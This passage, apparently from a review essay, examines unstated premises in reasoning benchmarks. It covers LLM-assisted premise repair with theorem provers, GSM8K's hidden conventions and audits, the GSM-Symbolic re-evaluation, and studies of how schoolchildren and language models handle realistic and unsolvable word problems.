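4. Another program looks for statements in the claim that closely resemble statements in the premises. It turns each statement into a stock English sentence, represents the sentence as a vector, and measures the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the best match exceeds a threshold, the two statements count as the same. A small language model also flags pairs that contradict each other.
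5. A SAT solver tests whether the premises entail the claim.

Suppose the claim about the tiger is that it is moving, or agent(move, tiger). The cosine between this and agent(walk, tiger) is 0.85, which is above a threshold of 0.6, so both become x₁:

Premise: x₁ ∧ x₂
Claim: x₁

The claim now follows without anyone writing the rule that whatever walks moves, because the similarity score stands in for it. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so from "A tiger is moving" this method would also prove that a tiger is walking, even if the tiger is swimming.

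Feng and Hunter tested the pipeline on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task and on the ART stories. The table shows how often it proved the claim in 400 items from each, all of which had a marked answer saying that the claim follows:

| Added premises | ART stories | Argument task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 29.3% |
| One, written by people | 55.8% | 30.3% |
| One, written by DeepSeek | 64.5% | 47.8% |
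| Two, written by DeepSeek | 67.3% | 51.8% |
| Three, written by DeepSeek | 73.3% | 56.3% |

Feng and Hunter take the rise as evidence that several steps of reasoning matter, but the first two rows make this doubtful. The pipeline "proved" more than half of the story endings with nothing added, although these items are supposed to lack a premise. Adding the correct human warrant, the premise the arguments lacked, raised the number proved by only four out of 400.

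The way the solver works suggests another explanation. The formulas contain "and" and "not" but no "if... then", so in sentences without negation, the proof succeeds only if every part of the claim has a close match in the premises. Three sentences offer more chances of a match than one. DeepSeek's prompt includes the claim and forbids repeating it, but the matching step still favors sentences close to it.

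The pipeline can at least distinguish some good premises from bad ones. Feng and Hunter also had DeepSeek write unhelpful premises, which left the claim unsupported or contradicted it. On a balanced set of 400 items, the best F1 score for recognizing entailment with three of DeepSeek's premises was 0.67 on the stories and 0.59 on the arguments, compared with 0.44 and 0.19 with human premises. For recognizing that a claim does not follow, the best score was about 0.75 with three of DeepSeek's premises and 0.67 with human ones, which a program could match by always giving that answer. These scores are somewhat inflated, because each uses the thresholds that worked best on the same items.

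Some of the answers counted as errors may also be correct. In one story, Jane teaches piano, and she spends the morning sipping coffee and reading a book. The premise marked as missing is that none of her students had a lesson that day. This explains how she had time to read, but she could have gone swimming instead, so a solver that answers "does not follow" is right by the formal standard.

### Repairing explanations with failed proofs

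A failed proof can show a model where to look for the missing premise. This is how the two repair systems of Quan, Valentino and colleagues made more WorldTree explanations provable. Those explanations contain up to 16 sentences. The researchers also tested shorter ones, from e-SNLI, which has one sentence for each pair, and from QASC, a set of science questions with about two facts each. These are the shares of 100 explanations that the prover accepted before and after repair:

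| System and model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 system, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| 2024 system, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| 2025 system, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

A QASC example shows the method working as intended. The conclusion is that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids, a kind of fat. The original explanation says that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins, and that proteins are sometimes coats of a virus. In simplified form, the useful part is:

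∃x ∃y (Virus(x) ∧ Has(x, y) ∧ Envelope(y) ∧ MadeOf(y, phospholipids))
Query: ∃x ∃y (Virus(x) ∧ Has(x, y) ∧ Coating(y) ∧ MadeOf(y, phospholipids))

The proof gets stuck between "envelope" and "coating". The model then added that an envelope can be considered a type of coating:

∀y (Envelope(y) → Coating(y))

The query follows once this rule is included. The model also added that phospholipids are a component of the envelope, which more or less repeats the explanation.

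Telling GPT-4o where the proof failed makes a large difference. When Quan and colleagues told it only whether the explanation was provable, the 2025 system's final score fell from 56% to 17% on WorldTree and from 79% to 56% on QASC. This is good evidence that the model was using the prover's feedback rather than just succeeding through repeated attempts.

But sometimes the repair only changes a sentence's wording, without adding any missing knowledge. In an e-SNLI example from the 2024 system, the premise describes a bartender dressed in black, and the conclusion is that there is a person in black. The model first wrote that a person *wearing* black is in black, and the proof failed. The proof succeeded once the model changed "wearing" to "dressed in", which matches the wording of the premise.

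### False premises and restated conclusions

Another e-SNLI repair shows how close a useful rule can come to a restatement. A woman in a wicker chair peruses a photo album, and the conclusion is that there is a lady with a book. The human explanation said that the lady was looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. After two rounds, the model had split this into two rules and added a third. If we call the woman Ann, the accepted version is roughly:

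Woman(ann) ∧ PhotoAlbum(album) ∧ Peruses(ann, album)
∀x (Woman(x) → Lady(x))
∀y (PhotoAlbum(y) → Book(y))
∀x ∀y (Woman(x) ∧ PhotoAlbum(y) ∧ Peruses(x, y) → With(x, y))
Query: ∃x ∃y (Lady(x) ∧ Book(y) ∧ With(x, y))

In English, the third rule was that a woman who is perusing a photo album is with a book. The rule only links the premise to something close to the conclusion, so it is hardly better than Govier's all-purpose addition, "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion".

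A prover cannot rule out such additions. Let P be the stated premises, Q the conclusion and A whatever the model adds. If P and A together entail Q, then A by itself entails P → Q, which is Govier's conditional. That conditional alone would be enough to complete the proof.

A better rule is more general. "Whoever peruses something has it with them" would also complete the proof, and it applies to men and newspapers too. People can therefore test it on other cases, and they would soon find one where it fails, such as someone perusing a menu on a restaurant's wall. The narrow rule about women and photo albums is harder to refute but gives less independent support.

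In the opposite case, A entails Q without the stated premise P. This is easy to detect by deleting P and rerunning the proof. The test would not work for the virus question, which has no separate premise, so the explanation has to support the conclusion by itself.

The precautions in these studies guard against false premises better than against restatements. Jayaweera and colleagues prompt for concrete, widely accepted facts but do not later check that the model supplies them. Feng and Hunter forbid repetition in the prompt but do not check whether DeepSeek's premises are true. The 2025 repair system removes sentences that the proof did not use, which eliminates padding but keeps any sentence that restates the conclusion, because the proof uses it.

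Removing that system's check on words such as "all" and "some" hardly changed how many explanations the prover accepted. With DeepSeek-V3, the share accepted went from 95% to 96% on e-SNLI and from 73% to 70% on WorldTree. But errors in these words became more common in a sample of formal translations that Quan and colleagues checked by hand, rising by seven percentage points to 38% on WorldTree. The prover's acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the premises are true.

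Quan and colleagues had people check the explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had repaired in the 2024 system. The raters judged whether each explanation was factually correct and whether it was trivial, meaning that it only repeated or paraphrased the premise and conclusion. They found no trivial explanations in e-SNLI and relatively few elsewhere, mostly among WorldTree's longer explanations. This is encouraging, but the test is lenient. An explanation like the one about the photo album could pass because its other two rules are informative.

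The raters found no false statements in the e-SNLI and WorldTree explanations. In QASC the error rates were 2.27% for GPT-3.5 and 1.82% for GPT-4, or about one explanation each. Most of the errors were overgeneralizations, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs. Snakes are tetrapods and have no limbs, so the model had stated a default rule as a universal one.

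## GSM8K: unstated conventions in school arithmetic problems

School arithmetic problems also leave assumptions unstated, but these assumptions vary much less than those in everyday arguments. In a problem about eating apples, the reader usually has to assume that people eat the same number every day, and in a problem about selling milk, that nobody spilled any. GSM8K, the best-known collection of such problems, is full of these assumptions, and the best language models now match nearly all of its reference answers. But the assumptions are so regular that a model can supply them by following a learned pattern, so a high score is weak evidence that the model can tell when an unstated rule applies.

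### Writing and grading the problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K as a test for OpenAI's language models. It has about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one.

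Contractors wrote the problems. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many benchmarks, other contractors then solved each one, and a problem entered the dataset only if the two answers matched. This check removed many problems on which two people would make different assumptions, which is probably one reason the remaining gaps are so regular.

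Every problem comes with a worked solution in English, but researchers usually grade only the final number. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) uses a program that looks for a number after the words "The final answer is" and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the response. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that flawed reasoning can reach the right number, but they still labelled solutions as correct based only on the final number when they trained a *verifier*, a second model that picks the most promising of 100 attempted solutions.

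### How old is Jayden?

In one GSM8K problem, Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age in 3 years, Ernesto is 11, and the question is how old Jayden is now. The marked answer is 4. Let J and E be their ages now, and J₃ and E₃ their ages in three years. The problem gives two equations:

J₃ = E₃ / 2
E = 11

These do not determine J, because nothing connects the ages now with the ages in three years. As far as the equations go, Ernesto could be 20 in three years and Jayden 10, and Jayden could be any age today. The missing rule is that everyone ages three years in three years:

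J₃ = J + 3
E₃ = E + 3

Then E₃ = 11 + 3 = 14, so J₃ = 14 / 2 = 7, and J = 7 − 3 = 4. The solution uses the rule twice, first to add 3 years to Ernesto's age and then to subtract 3 from Jayden's. Someone who forgets to apply it to Ernesto will halve 11, subtract 3 and answer 2.5.

The rule has almost no exceptions while both people are alive, and it is nearly part of the meaning of "age". On Brandom's view, a reader needs no hidden premise here, but an equation solver needs the two extra lines.

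Most people would skip those lines and write J + 3 = (11 + 3) / 2 directly. This applies the rule while translating the problem into an equation, so anyone who checks only the equation won't notice that the problem never stated the rule.

### Conventions that recur

Some GSM8K problems need background knowledge, such as the number of days in a week, as Cobbe and colleagues note. Many also need assumptions that are not really knowledge. The table shows some of both. Most of its problems are examples from Cobbe and colleagues or from *KisMATH* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025). The problem about computers is from a set of eight worked examples that researchers commonly put in the prompt before each GSM8K question.

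| Convention | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Units have their standard size | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each eat? | 6, if a dozen is 12 |
| Rates stay constant | Two neighbors each eat 4 apples a day. How many do they eat in 30 days? | 240, if every day is the same |
| Nothing gets lost | Mrs. Lim gets 200 gallons of milk from her cows, sells some at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. What was her revenue? | $616, if nobody spilled or drank any |
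| Nothing was there before | Adrianne gets 20 beads from her mother, 30 from her sister and 40 from a friend. How many does she have? | 90, if she had none to begin with |
| Nobody unmentioned takes part | Of 600 burritos at a picnic, 50 students get ten each and their teacher eats 20. How many are left? | 80, if nobody else ate any |
| Each person takes one | Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April, and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell? | 72, if each friend bought one clip |
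| Both end days count | A room has nine computers, and workers install five more each day from Monday to Thursday. How many are there now? | 29, if that makes four days |

These gaps are of different kinds. The size of a dozen is part of the word's meaning, while a constant rate is a default rule that real neighbors would break if they ran out of apples. The assumption that each friend bought exactly one clip is purely a convention of the exercise. A shopkeeper who knew only that 48 customers had bought clips would not assume that 48 clips had been sold. If each friend had bought two, Natalia would have sold 144 clips in the two months.

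Problem writers state some of these assumptions and omit others. One problem about dumplings mentions that there were no leftovers, and one about a party counts the hostess among the six people there. Mrs. Lim's problem doesn't mention whether any milk was spilled.

A single problem can rely on several conventions. In one GSM8K problem, Jon finishes a triathlon in 40 minutes of swimming, 80 of cycling and 50 of running. James swims 10% faster, takes 5 minutes longer on the bike and finishes 10 minutes after Jon. The marked answer for James's run is 59 minutes (180 − 36 − 85). This assumes that neither man spends time changing between stages, or that both spend the same amount. It also assumes that "10% faster" means 10% less time. If James's speed were 10% higher, he would swim for about 36.4 minutes and run for about 58.6.

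### Two audits of the problems

Saha and colleagues looked for faulty problems in a random sample of 1,000 test set problems. They had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, solve them, and examined those where its answer differed from the marked answer. They found 9 ambiguous problems and 11 whose marked answers were wrong.

In one ambiguous problem, Gene is sewing a quilt from souvenir T-shirts, one from each vacation. He has taken four vacations a year since he was 23, and he is now 34. The marked answer is 44 shirts, which comes from subtracting 23 from 34 to get 11 years of vacations. This counts only one of the two end years. If Gene traveled at both 23 and 34, he may have had 12 years of vacations and 48 shirts. In the computer problem, however, both Monday and Thursday count, so this is one of the few places where the conventions of school problems conflict.

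The problem about the neighbors' apples has a wrong answer, 150. No convention could justify its worked solution, which adds 4 and 1 to get 5 apples a day, as if the second neighbor ate only one.

One of the three sample problems in Cobbe and colleagues' paper also has a wrong answer. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six people. Three of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution counts 3 extra sodas as drunk and gets 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors, and the 20 faulty ones in Saha and colleagues' sample come to exactly 2%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because Saha and colleagues examined only the problems where o3 disagreed with the marked answer. They would have missed any problem where o3 made the same assumption or mistake as the person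 who marked the answer.

For the same reason, the count of nine ambiguous problems doesn't measure how many problems have unstated assumptions. The problem about Natalia's clips would easily pass this audit, because nearly everyone would assume one clip per friend and o3 would solve the problem the same way.

In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, mathematics education researchers Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) classified 100 randomly chosen GSM8K problems. They expected all of them to be *standard*, meaning that straightforward arithmetic with the given numbers solves them, but classified 95 that way. Three others were odd but solvable, such as one about the last 27 unicorns in the world. The remaining two needed real-world knowledge or assumptions, without which the arithmetic would give an unrealistic answer. With a sample this small, the true share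 of such problems could be from well under 1% to about 7%.

The educators' 2% figure covers only the GSM8K problems where the usual assumption gives a bad answer. Other problems also depend on unstated rules. Those about Jayden's age, Mrs. Lim's milk and Adrianne's beads do, but they fit the definition of a standard problem because the usual assumption gives the marked answer. Even the unicorn problem relies on an ordinary convention. One third of the unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of the "Scottish unicorns" are female, so the answer is 6 only if no unicorns live in the rest of Scotland.

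### Turning word problems into code and proofs

When people rewrite these problems as computer programs, they have to supply the missing facts. Długosz and colleagues did this by hand for the eight worked examples. Their Python program for the computer problem begins with three values:

computers_before = 9
computers_installed_per_day = 5
number_of_days = 4

The problem states the first two values, but getting the 4 requires knowing the order of the days of the week and deciding to count both Monday and Thursday. Another version, written in English, includes "Number of days from monday to thursday: 4" in a list headed "Given". Running the program checks the multiplication and addition, but not the decision to count both days. With a 3 in the last line, it would still run without error and output 24.

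In larger collections, a language model makes these decisions. *TinyGSM* (2023) consists of GSM8K-style problems with Python solutions, and GPT-3.5 wrote both.

Formal proof is stricter, because a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the listed premises. Zhou and colleagues used automatic translation to check quantitative reasoning in this way in 2024. A direct translation of Jayden's problem would be:

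E = 11, J₃ = E₃ / 2 ⊢ J = 4

The sign ⊢ means that what follows it can be proved from what comes before. Lean could prove this statement false, since E = 11, E₃ = 20, J₃ = 10 and J = 1 satisfy both premises but not the conclusion. Adding the two aging equations to the premises makes the proof easy. The proof is just as easy if the translator replaces the second premise with J + 3 = (E + 3) / 2, but then the aging rule never appears as a separate line that someone could question.

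Checking a solution one step at a time can hide the unstated rule even better. *Safe* (2025) prompts a model to translate each step of a model-written solution into Lean, with instructions that some steps need no checking or are beyond what Lean can handle. Suppose a solution contains the step "In three years Ernesto will be 11 + 3 = 14". If the translator writes only 11 + 3 = 14, Lean will confirm the sum without checking the rule that people get one year older each year.

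A translator that is good at supplying missing premises may also repair mistakes it should preserve. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench* on 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions to GSM8K and three harder sets of problems. They altered each correct step to make it wrong and had eight systems translate both versions into Lean. An accurate translation of a wrong step should be false, so if Lean could prove a system's translation of a wrong step, they called the result a *silent correction*.

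All four systems trained specially for translation often made wrong steps provable. The better one of these systems was at translating correct steps into provable statements, the more often it also did this to wrong ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. In one case, a specialized system changed an unknown x from a real number to a whole number. No whole number satisfies the problem's premise that 3ˣ = 5, so the premises became contradictory and the wrong conclusion followed from them.

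For word problems, a successful proof therefore does not show whether the model that solved the problem used the missing rule correctly or the translator added it afterwards. The repair systems of Quan and colleagues have a similar weakness, since a model keeps revising an explanation until the prover accepts it.

### Gaps that a template can fill

Because the conventions are so regular, a solver can get the right answers without considering them at all. Take all problems of the form "in n years, A will be half of B's age, and B is now E years old". The aging rule gives A's age now as:

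(E + n) / 2 − n = (E − n) / 2

The right-hand side amounts to subtracting the number of years from the older person's age and halving the result. For Jayden this gives (11 − 3) / 2 = 4. The calculation doesn't use anyone's age in three years. A student who had noticed that this method works could answer every such problem correctly without knowing why it works. The method fails if "half" becomes "a third". If Ernesto were 12, Jayden would have to be (12 + 3) / 3 − 3 = 2, but subtracting three and dividing by three gives (12 − 3) / 3 = 3.

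There are signs that language models can do better on GSM8K by learning its patterns, though they probably don't store one recipe per type of problem. Cobbe and colleagues trained models directly on its problems and extrapolated that this method would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%. Two years later, *TinyGSM* raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2% by training it on imitation problems, and passed 80% with the help of a verifier. A model this small has little room for general knowledge of the world, but it could learn what kinds of assumption these problems need, along with a good deal of arithmetic procedure.

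Saha and colleagues also describe GSM8K's texts as having a simple and largely fixed structure. They gave 15 models worked solutions and blocked them from using parts of those solutions when producing the final answer. Blocking the mathematical expressions changed the answer in 70.9% of cases on average, while blocking all the other words changed it in only 10.3%. There was no such clear difference on harder competition problems. This fits the idea that the surrounding words matter little in GSM8K, but it is weak evidence about unstated rules, because a worked solution has already applied them by the end and its last expression usually contains the answer.

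### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested how much models depended on the familiar form of GSM8K's problems. For their benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, they turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. They concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning and relied on patterns from their training data.

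A separate test used problems with added clauses that had no bearing on the answer. For example, one could add to Mrs. Lim's problem that five of the gallons came from her oldest cow. Writers of school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't use, so the convention that every number matters is fairly safe. A model that subtracts the five gallons is applying this convention where it doesn't hold. The test is therefore more relevant to unstated rules than changing names and numbers is.

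In 2026, Długosz and colleagues re-examined the results on problems with changed names and numbers. They reran 20 of the 25 models, leaving out four from OpenAI and one they could not get to work. Their main concern was that the 5,000 new versions come from only 100 problems, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If a problem is easy for a model, its correct answers on the 50 versions are not independent successes, and the model answers each original problem only once. So they used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty and estimates whether being a new version changes the odds of a correct answer.

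Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant fall when tested individually. But 20 such tests should produce about one false alarm, and after a standard correction for this, only the fall for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant. It scored 60.0% on the originals and 39.7% on the new versions.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions generally contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder for a language model without making the reasoning harder. In GSM-hard, an earlier variant that Strohmaier and colleagues describe, putting larger numbers into GSM8K's problems lowered the score of one version of GPT-3 from 19.7% to 5.0%. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant falls were no longer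 significant.

Phi-2 still scored lower on the new versions, except when it wrote a Python program and let the computer do the calculation. It then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. This suggests that phi-2 could set up the new problems about as well as the old ones but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

Of the remaining models, Google's gemma-2-9b and Mistral's Mathstral are the most likely to have relied on learned patterns. They did worse on the new versions only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain the drop. Neither result is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Długosz and colleagues concede that some models may simply be very sensitive to how a prompt is formatted.

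A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 original problems. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was about five points. Chance would be unlikely to produce this if the models' results were independent. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, which could be slightly easier than the new versions for every model, for example if the new versions contain larger numbers.

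So there is still a small general decline, but it does not show that language models lack reasoning. Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the test with irrelevant clauses, so their re-evaluation does not change that result. They also tested no recent models and none with more than 27 billion parameters, so their results are little evidence about the best current ones.

GSM-Symbolic changes names and numbers but leaves every convention in place, so even a large and certain decline would not have shown that models fail to supply unstated rules. The recipe for Jayden's age would solve all 50 versions as long as "half" stayed the same. The test can detect a model that remembers the answers to particular problems, and on this point the results are rather favorable to the models. Google's gemma-2-27b-it, the largest model in the rerun, could not have solved the new versions by remembering answers,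 yet it solved 87.6% of them, compared with 90.0% of the originals.

### Scores near the ceiling

GSM8K no longer separates the leading models. Strohmaier and colleagues graded answers to their sample of 100 problems by hand and found 82.6% acceptable for GPT-3.5, 98.0% for GPT-5 and 98.6% for o3. *GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly lower scores of 95.0% for GPT-5, 95.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 95.8% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from 2026. If about 2% of the problems are faulty, they could account for up to half of these remaining errors. A perfect score would be suspicious, because a model would have to give the expected answer even to faulty problems, such as 150 for the problem about apples.

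Yuan and colleagues also turned the problems into series of pictures, in which a viewer has to count objects, read price signs and infer a purchase from money changing hands. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 59%, compared with 91% for people. Models are much worse than people at recovering unstated information from pictures, but some of their errors came from misreading the pictures, so the gap doesn't show that they lack the conventions of school arithmetic.

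A high score on the written problems is some evidence that a model can handle unstated rules. The answer to Jayden's problem depends on the aging rule, and models that solve thousands of such problems, including ones with new numbers, must be doing something that has the same effect as applying it. If having a concept means being ready to draw the right inferences, as Brandom holds, then following a pattern reliably enough may count as knowing the rule.

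But knowing a rule includes knowing when not to use it. Someone who understands ages would not add three years to the age of a cartoon character who has been ten for decades. GSM8K rarely tests this. If the educators' sample is representative, a model that never considered whether the usual assumptions were realistic would lose only about two points, roughly as many as it could lose to the faulty problems. The models in Strohmaier and colleagues' study did worse on problems chosen because the usual assumptions fail.

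## Word problems where the real world changes the answer

Mathematics educators have long studied problems in which the usual assumptions fail, so the obvious arithmetic gives an answer that doesn't fit the situation. They call these problems *problematic*, unlike the standard problems that make up most of GSM8K. Schoolchildren mostly do the arithmetic anyway. Recent language models usually take the situation into account, but they often fail to object when a problem lacks a fact that common sense cannot supply.

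### Buses and planks

In a well-known problematic problem, 328 senior citizens are going on a trip, each bus seats 40, and the question is how many buses they need so that everyone can go. The obvious operation is division:

328 / 40 = 8.2

Eight buses would leave eight people behind, and nobody can hire a fifth of a bus, so the answer is 9. The problem states that everyone must get a seat but not that buses come in whole numbers. Other problems require rounding down. If four grandchildren share 18 balloons equally, 18 / 4 = 4.5, so each child gets 4.

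Another classic concerns Steve, who has bought four planks, each 2.5 meters long, and wants to know how many 1-meter planks he can get out of them. The total length is 10 meters, which suggests 10 planks. But each long plank yields two short ones and a half-meter offcut, and two offcuts don't make a usable plank:

Obvious: (4 × 2.5) / 1 = 10
Realistic: 4 × ⌊2.5 / 1⌋ = 4 × 2 = 8

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that if Steve had four containers with 2.5 liters of water in each, he could fill ten 1-liter bottles. Both problems use the same numbers, and their answers differ only because of an unstated fact about wood and water.

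Some of these word problems have no single answer. Bruce lives 17 kilometers from school and Alice lives 8 kilometers from the same school. How far apart do they live? Many pupils would add the numbers and get 25 kilometers, which is right only if Bruce and Alice live in opposite directions from the school. If they live in the same direction, the distance is 9 kilometers, and otherwise it is somewhere between 9 and 25. Common sense is enough to rule out joining Steve's offcuts, but not to work out where Alice lives relative to Bruce.

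### What schoolchildren do

In 1994, Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure gave 75 Belgian fifth-graders ten problematic problems, each matched with a standard one. They counted a reaction as realistic if either the answer or a comment next to it showed some thought about the situation. De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer later reported in a review, *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, that only 17% of the reactions were realistic. Two of the problems drew realistic reactions from about half of the pupils, and each of the other eight from 17% or fewer. Researchers found the same tendency in several other countries, including Japan and Venezuela.

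Pupils will calculate an answer even when the problem can't be solved. In a French study from 1980, first- and second-graders read that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and had to say how old the captain is, and 78% answered with a number such as 36.

One possible explanation is that children don't understand the situations. *The effect of word problem formulation on the realistic reactions*, a study of future primary school teachers, mentions this and another explanation, that schools treat word problems in a stereotyped way. The evidence favors the second. One 13-year-old told an interviewer that "you don't need to know outside things to get sums right". When 20 children met the buses problem in an ordinary arithmetic test, two gave a realistic answer. In a version where children had to order minivans for a party by telephone, 16 out of 20 did. The telephone may have helped by making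 it awkward to ask for 8.2 vehicles, but the children must already have known that they couldn't order part of a vehicle.

De Corte and colleagues think pupils have learned to assume that every word problem makes sense, contains all the information needed, and has one numerical answer, which comes from doing arithmetic with the given numbers, almost certainly all of them. GSM8K follows much the same conventions. De Corte and colleagues admit there is little direct evidence that pupils hold these beliefs, but they have some good indirect evidence. In several studies, researchers warned pupils that some problems might be unsolvable and asked them to mark those, but the warning had a weak effect at best.

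Teachers may also reward unrealistic answers, so a pupil who answers 10 to the planks problem may have correctly predicted what the marker will accept. When 332 student teachers solved seven problems of this kind, 52% of their answers were unrealistic. They then marked pupils' unrealistic answers as correct more often (56%) than realistic ones (47%).

### Five models on 287 problems

Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models and ran each problem five times per model. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, 100 from SVAMP, a collection of easier arithmetic problems, and 48 from mathematics education, including the international PISA tests. The other 39 were classics from research on schoolchildren. The researchers told the models only that they were solving a mathematical word problem. The first author read and classified all 7,175 answers, and a second rater checked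 8% of them.

The problems fall into four types, each with its own standard for an acceptable answer:

| Type | Number | Example | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 213 | Four bags hold 36 cookies in equal shares. How many are in each? | The correct result |
| Contextual | 27 | Steve's planks | One that takes the real situation into account |
| Weird | 20 | The last 27 unicorns in the world | The correct result, with or without a remark, or a refusal |
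| Nonsensical | 27 | The captain's age | A refusal, or a repair of the problem by changing it or adding an assumption |

On standard problems, accuracy ranged from 86% for the weakest model to 100% for o3, which solved all 213 in all five runs. On contextual problems, the share of answers that took the situation into account ranged from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3. One of these problems was about sales of Christmas cards in the three months after December, and o3 answered that they would be about zero because people stop buying the cards after Christmas.

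The models did worst on nonsensical problems. All five declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly when the question had nothing to do with the story, as in the captain problem. But o3 calculated an answer in 29% of its attempts. In up to another 16% of attempts, depending on the model, the answer mentioned the difficulty and then ignored it. For instance, GPT-4.1 wrote that it was unusual for Jill to have −3 peaches and then continued the calculation.

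These are the shares of acceptable answers on three of the four collections:

| Model | SVAMP | Mathematics education | Classics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.6% | 79.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 84.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.6% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| o3 | 91.6% | 100.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 97.9% | 80.0% |

SVAMP is the easiest collection, yet the later models all stay near 92% on it, probably because 9 of its 100 problems are nonsensical, presumably by mistake.

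In one classic problem, a man wants a rope long enough to stretch between two poles 12 meters apart, but has only pieces 1.5 meters long. How many must he tie together? Division gives 8, but every knot uses up some rope. If each knot takes 20 centimeters, nine pieces make 9 × 1.5 − 8 × 0.2 = 11.9 meters, which is too short, so he needs ten. Only one of the models' 25 attempts, by GPT-5, was acceptable.

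Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models don't make sense of word problems, because they produce text piece by piece without building a model of the situation. But this argument applies equally to the contextual problems that o3 got right, so it cannot explain why the models take account of Christmas but not knots. Their other explanation, that models have trained mostly on problems with a single numerical answer, is more plausible. It resembles the explanation for the schoolchildren's answers, and it implies that different training or prompting would help, as Strohmaier and colleagues expect.

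By the researchers' measures, o3 scored 85% on contextual problems, far above the Belgian fifth-graders' 17%. The sets of problems differ, but the scoring was stricter for the models, because only the children got credit for a realistic comment next to an unrealistic answer.

### Have the models seen the answers?

The models may have seen the classic problems in training, an advantage the children did not have. The problems have been in print for decades, and many websites reproduce them. The Colorado Department of Education, for example, prints some from the 1994 study and explains that most students calculate without considering the real world. A model trained on such pages could learn that the planks problem is a trick question without being able to handle a new problem like it.

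Strohmaier and colleagues checked for memorization by writing a new version of each of their 20 PISA problems, with the same mathematics in a different setting. o3 solved all 40 problems. This is reassuring about the PISA problems, but they wrote no new versions of the classic problems, where a memorized trick would help most. The rope problem dates from 1993 and the models still failed on it, which is some evidence against memorization. A better test would change the material. If Steve had four 2.5-meter lengths of steel chain, he could link the offcuts and get ten 1-meter lengths, but a model that had only memorized the trick would answer 8.

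GPT-5 scored about the same as o3 on the classic problems, but two models are too few to show that progress had stopped. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Deleting a needed premise

The captain problem is easy to recognize as absurd. A harder test removes one fact from a sensible problem. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, did this to 582 problems from GSM8K. In one of the originals, James runs three 60-meter sprints 3 times a week, so he runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 meters a week. Without the 60, we know only that he runs nine times the length of a sprint. Knowing about athletics doesn't help, because sprints vary in length.

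Let P be a problem's premises, Q its question and F(P, Q) the set of answers to Q that P entails. Fan and colleagues say that deleting a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if:

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without Pᵢ, Q)| ≠ 1

Under this definition, a problem has exactly one answer before the deletion but not after it. Taken literally, this rules out many ordinary problems. The stated premises about Jayden and Ernesto do not entail any age for Jayden, so F is empty even before the deletion. The definition works only if P also includes what readers supply for themselves, such as the rule that people age one year per year. In practice, a program deleted a number at random, and human checkers judged which problems were still solvable and discarded them.

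Fan and colleagues also made 300 cruder problems by attaching the wrong question to a story. One describes how many cookies Paco ate and then asks how many pencils "she" has. The table shows how often four of the models pointed out that information was missing and either declined to answer or asked for it. The last column gives their average response length in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Number deleted | Wrong question | Length, original → number deleted |
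|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 96.3% | 212 → 202 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 99.0% | 348 → 838 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 93.0% | 384 → 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 84.3% | 1,226 → 3,246 |

The models nearly always objected when the question was about a different subject from the rest of the problem, but they usually didn't when the problem still looked complete. They rarely refused answerable problems, and no model refused more than 1.4% of the original GSM8K problems.

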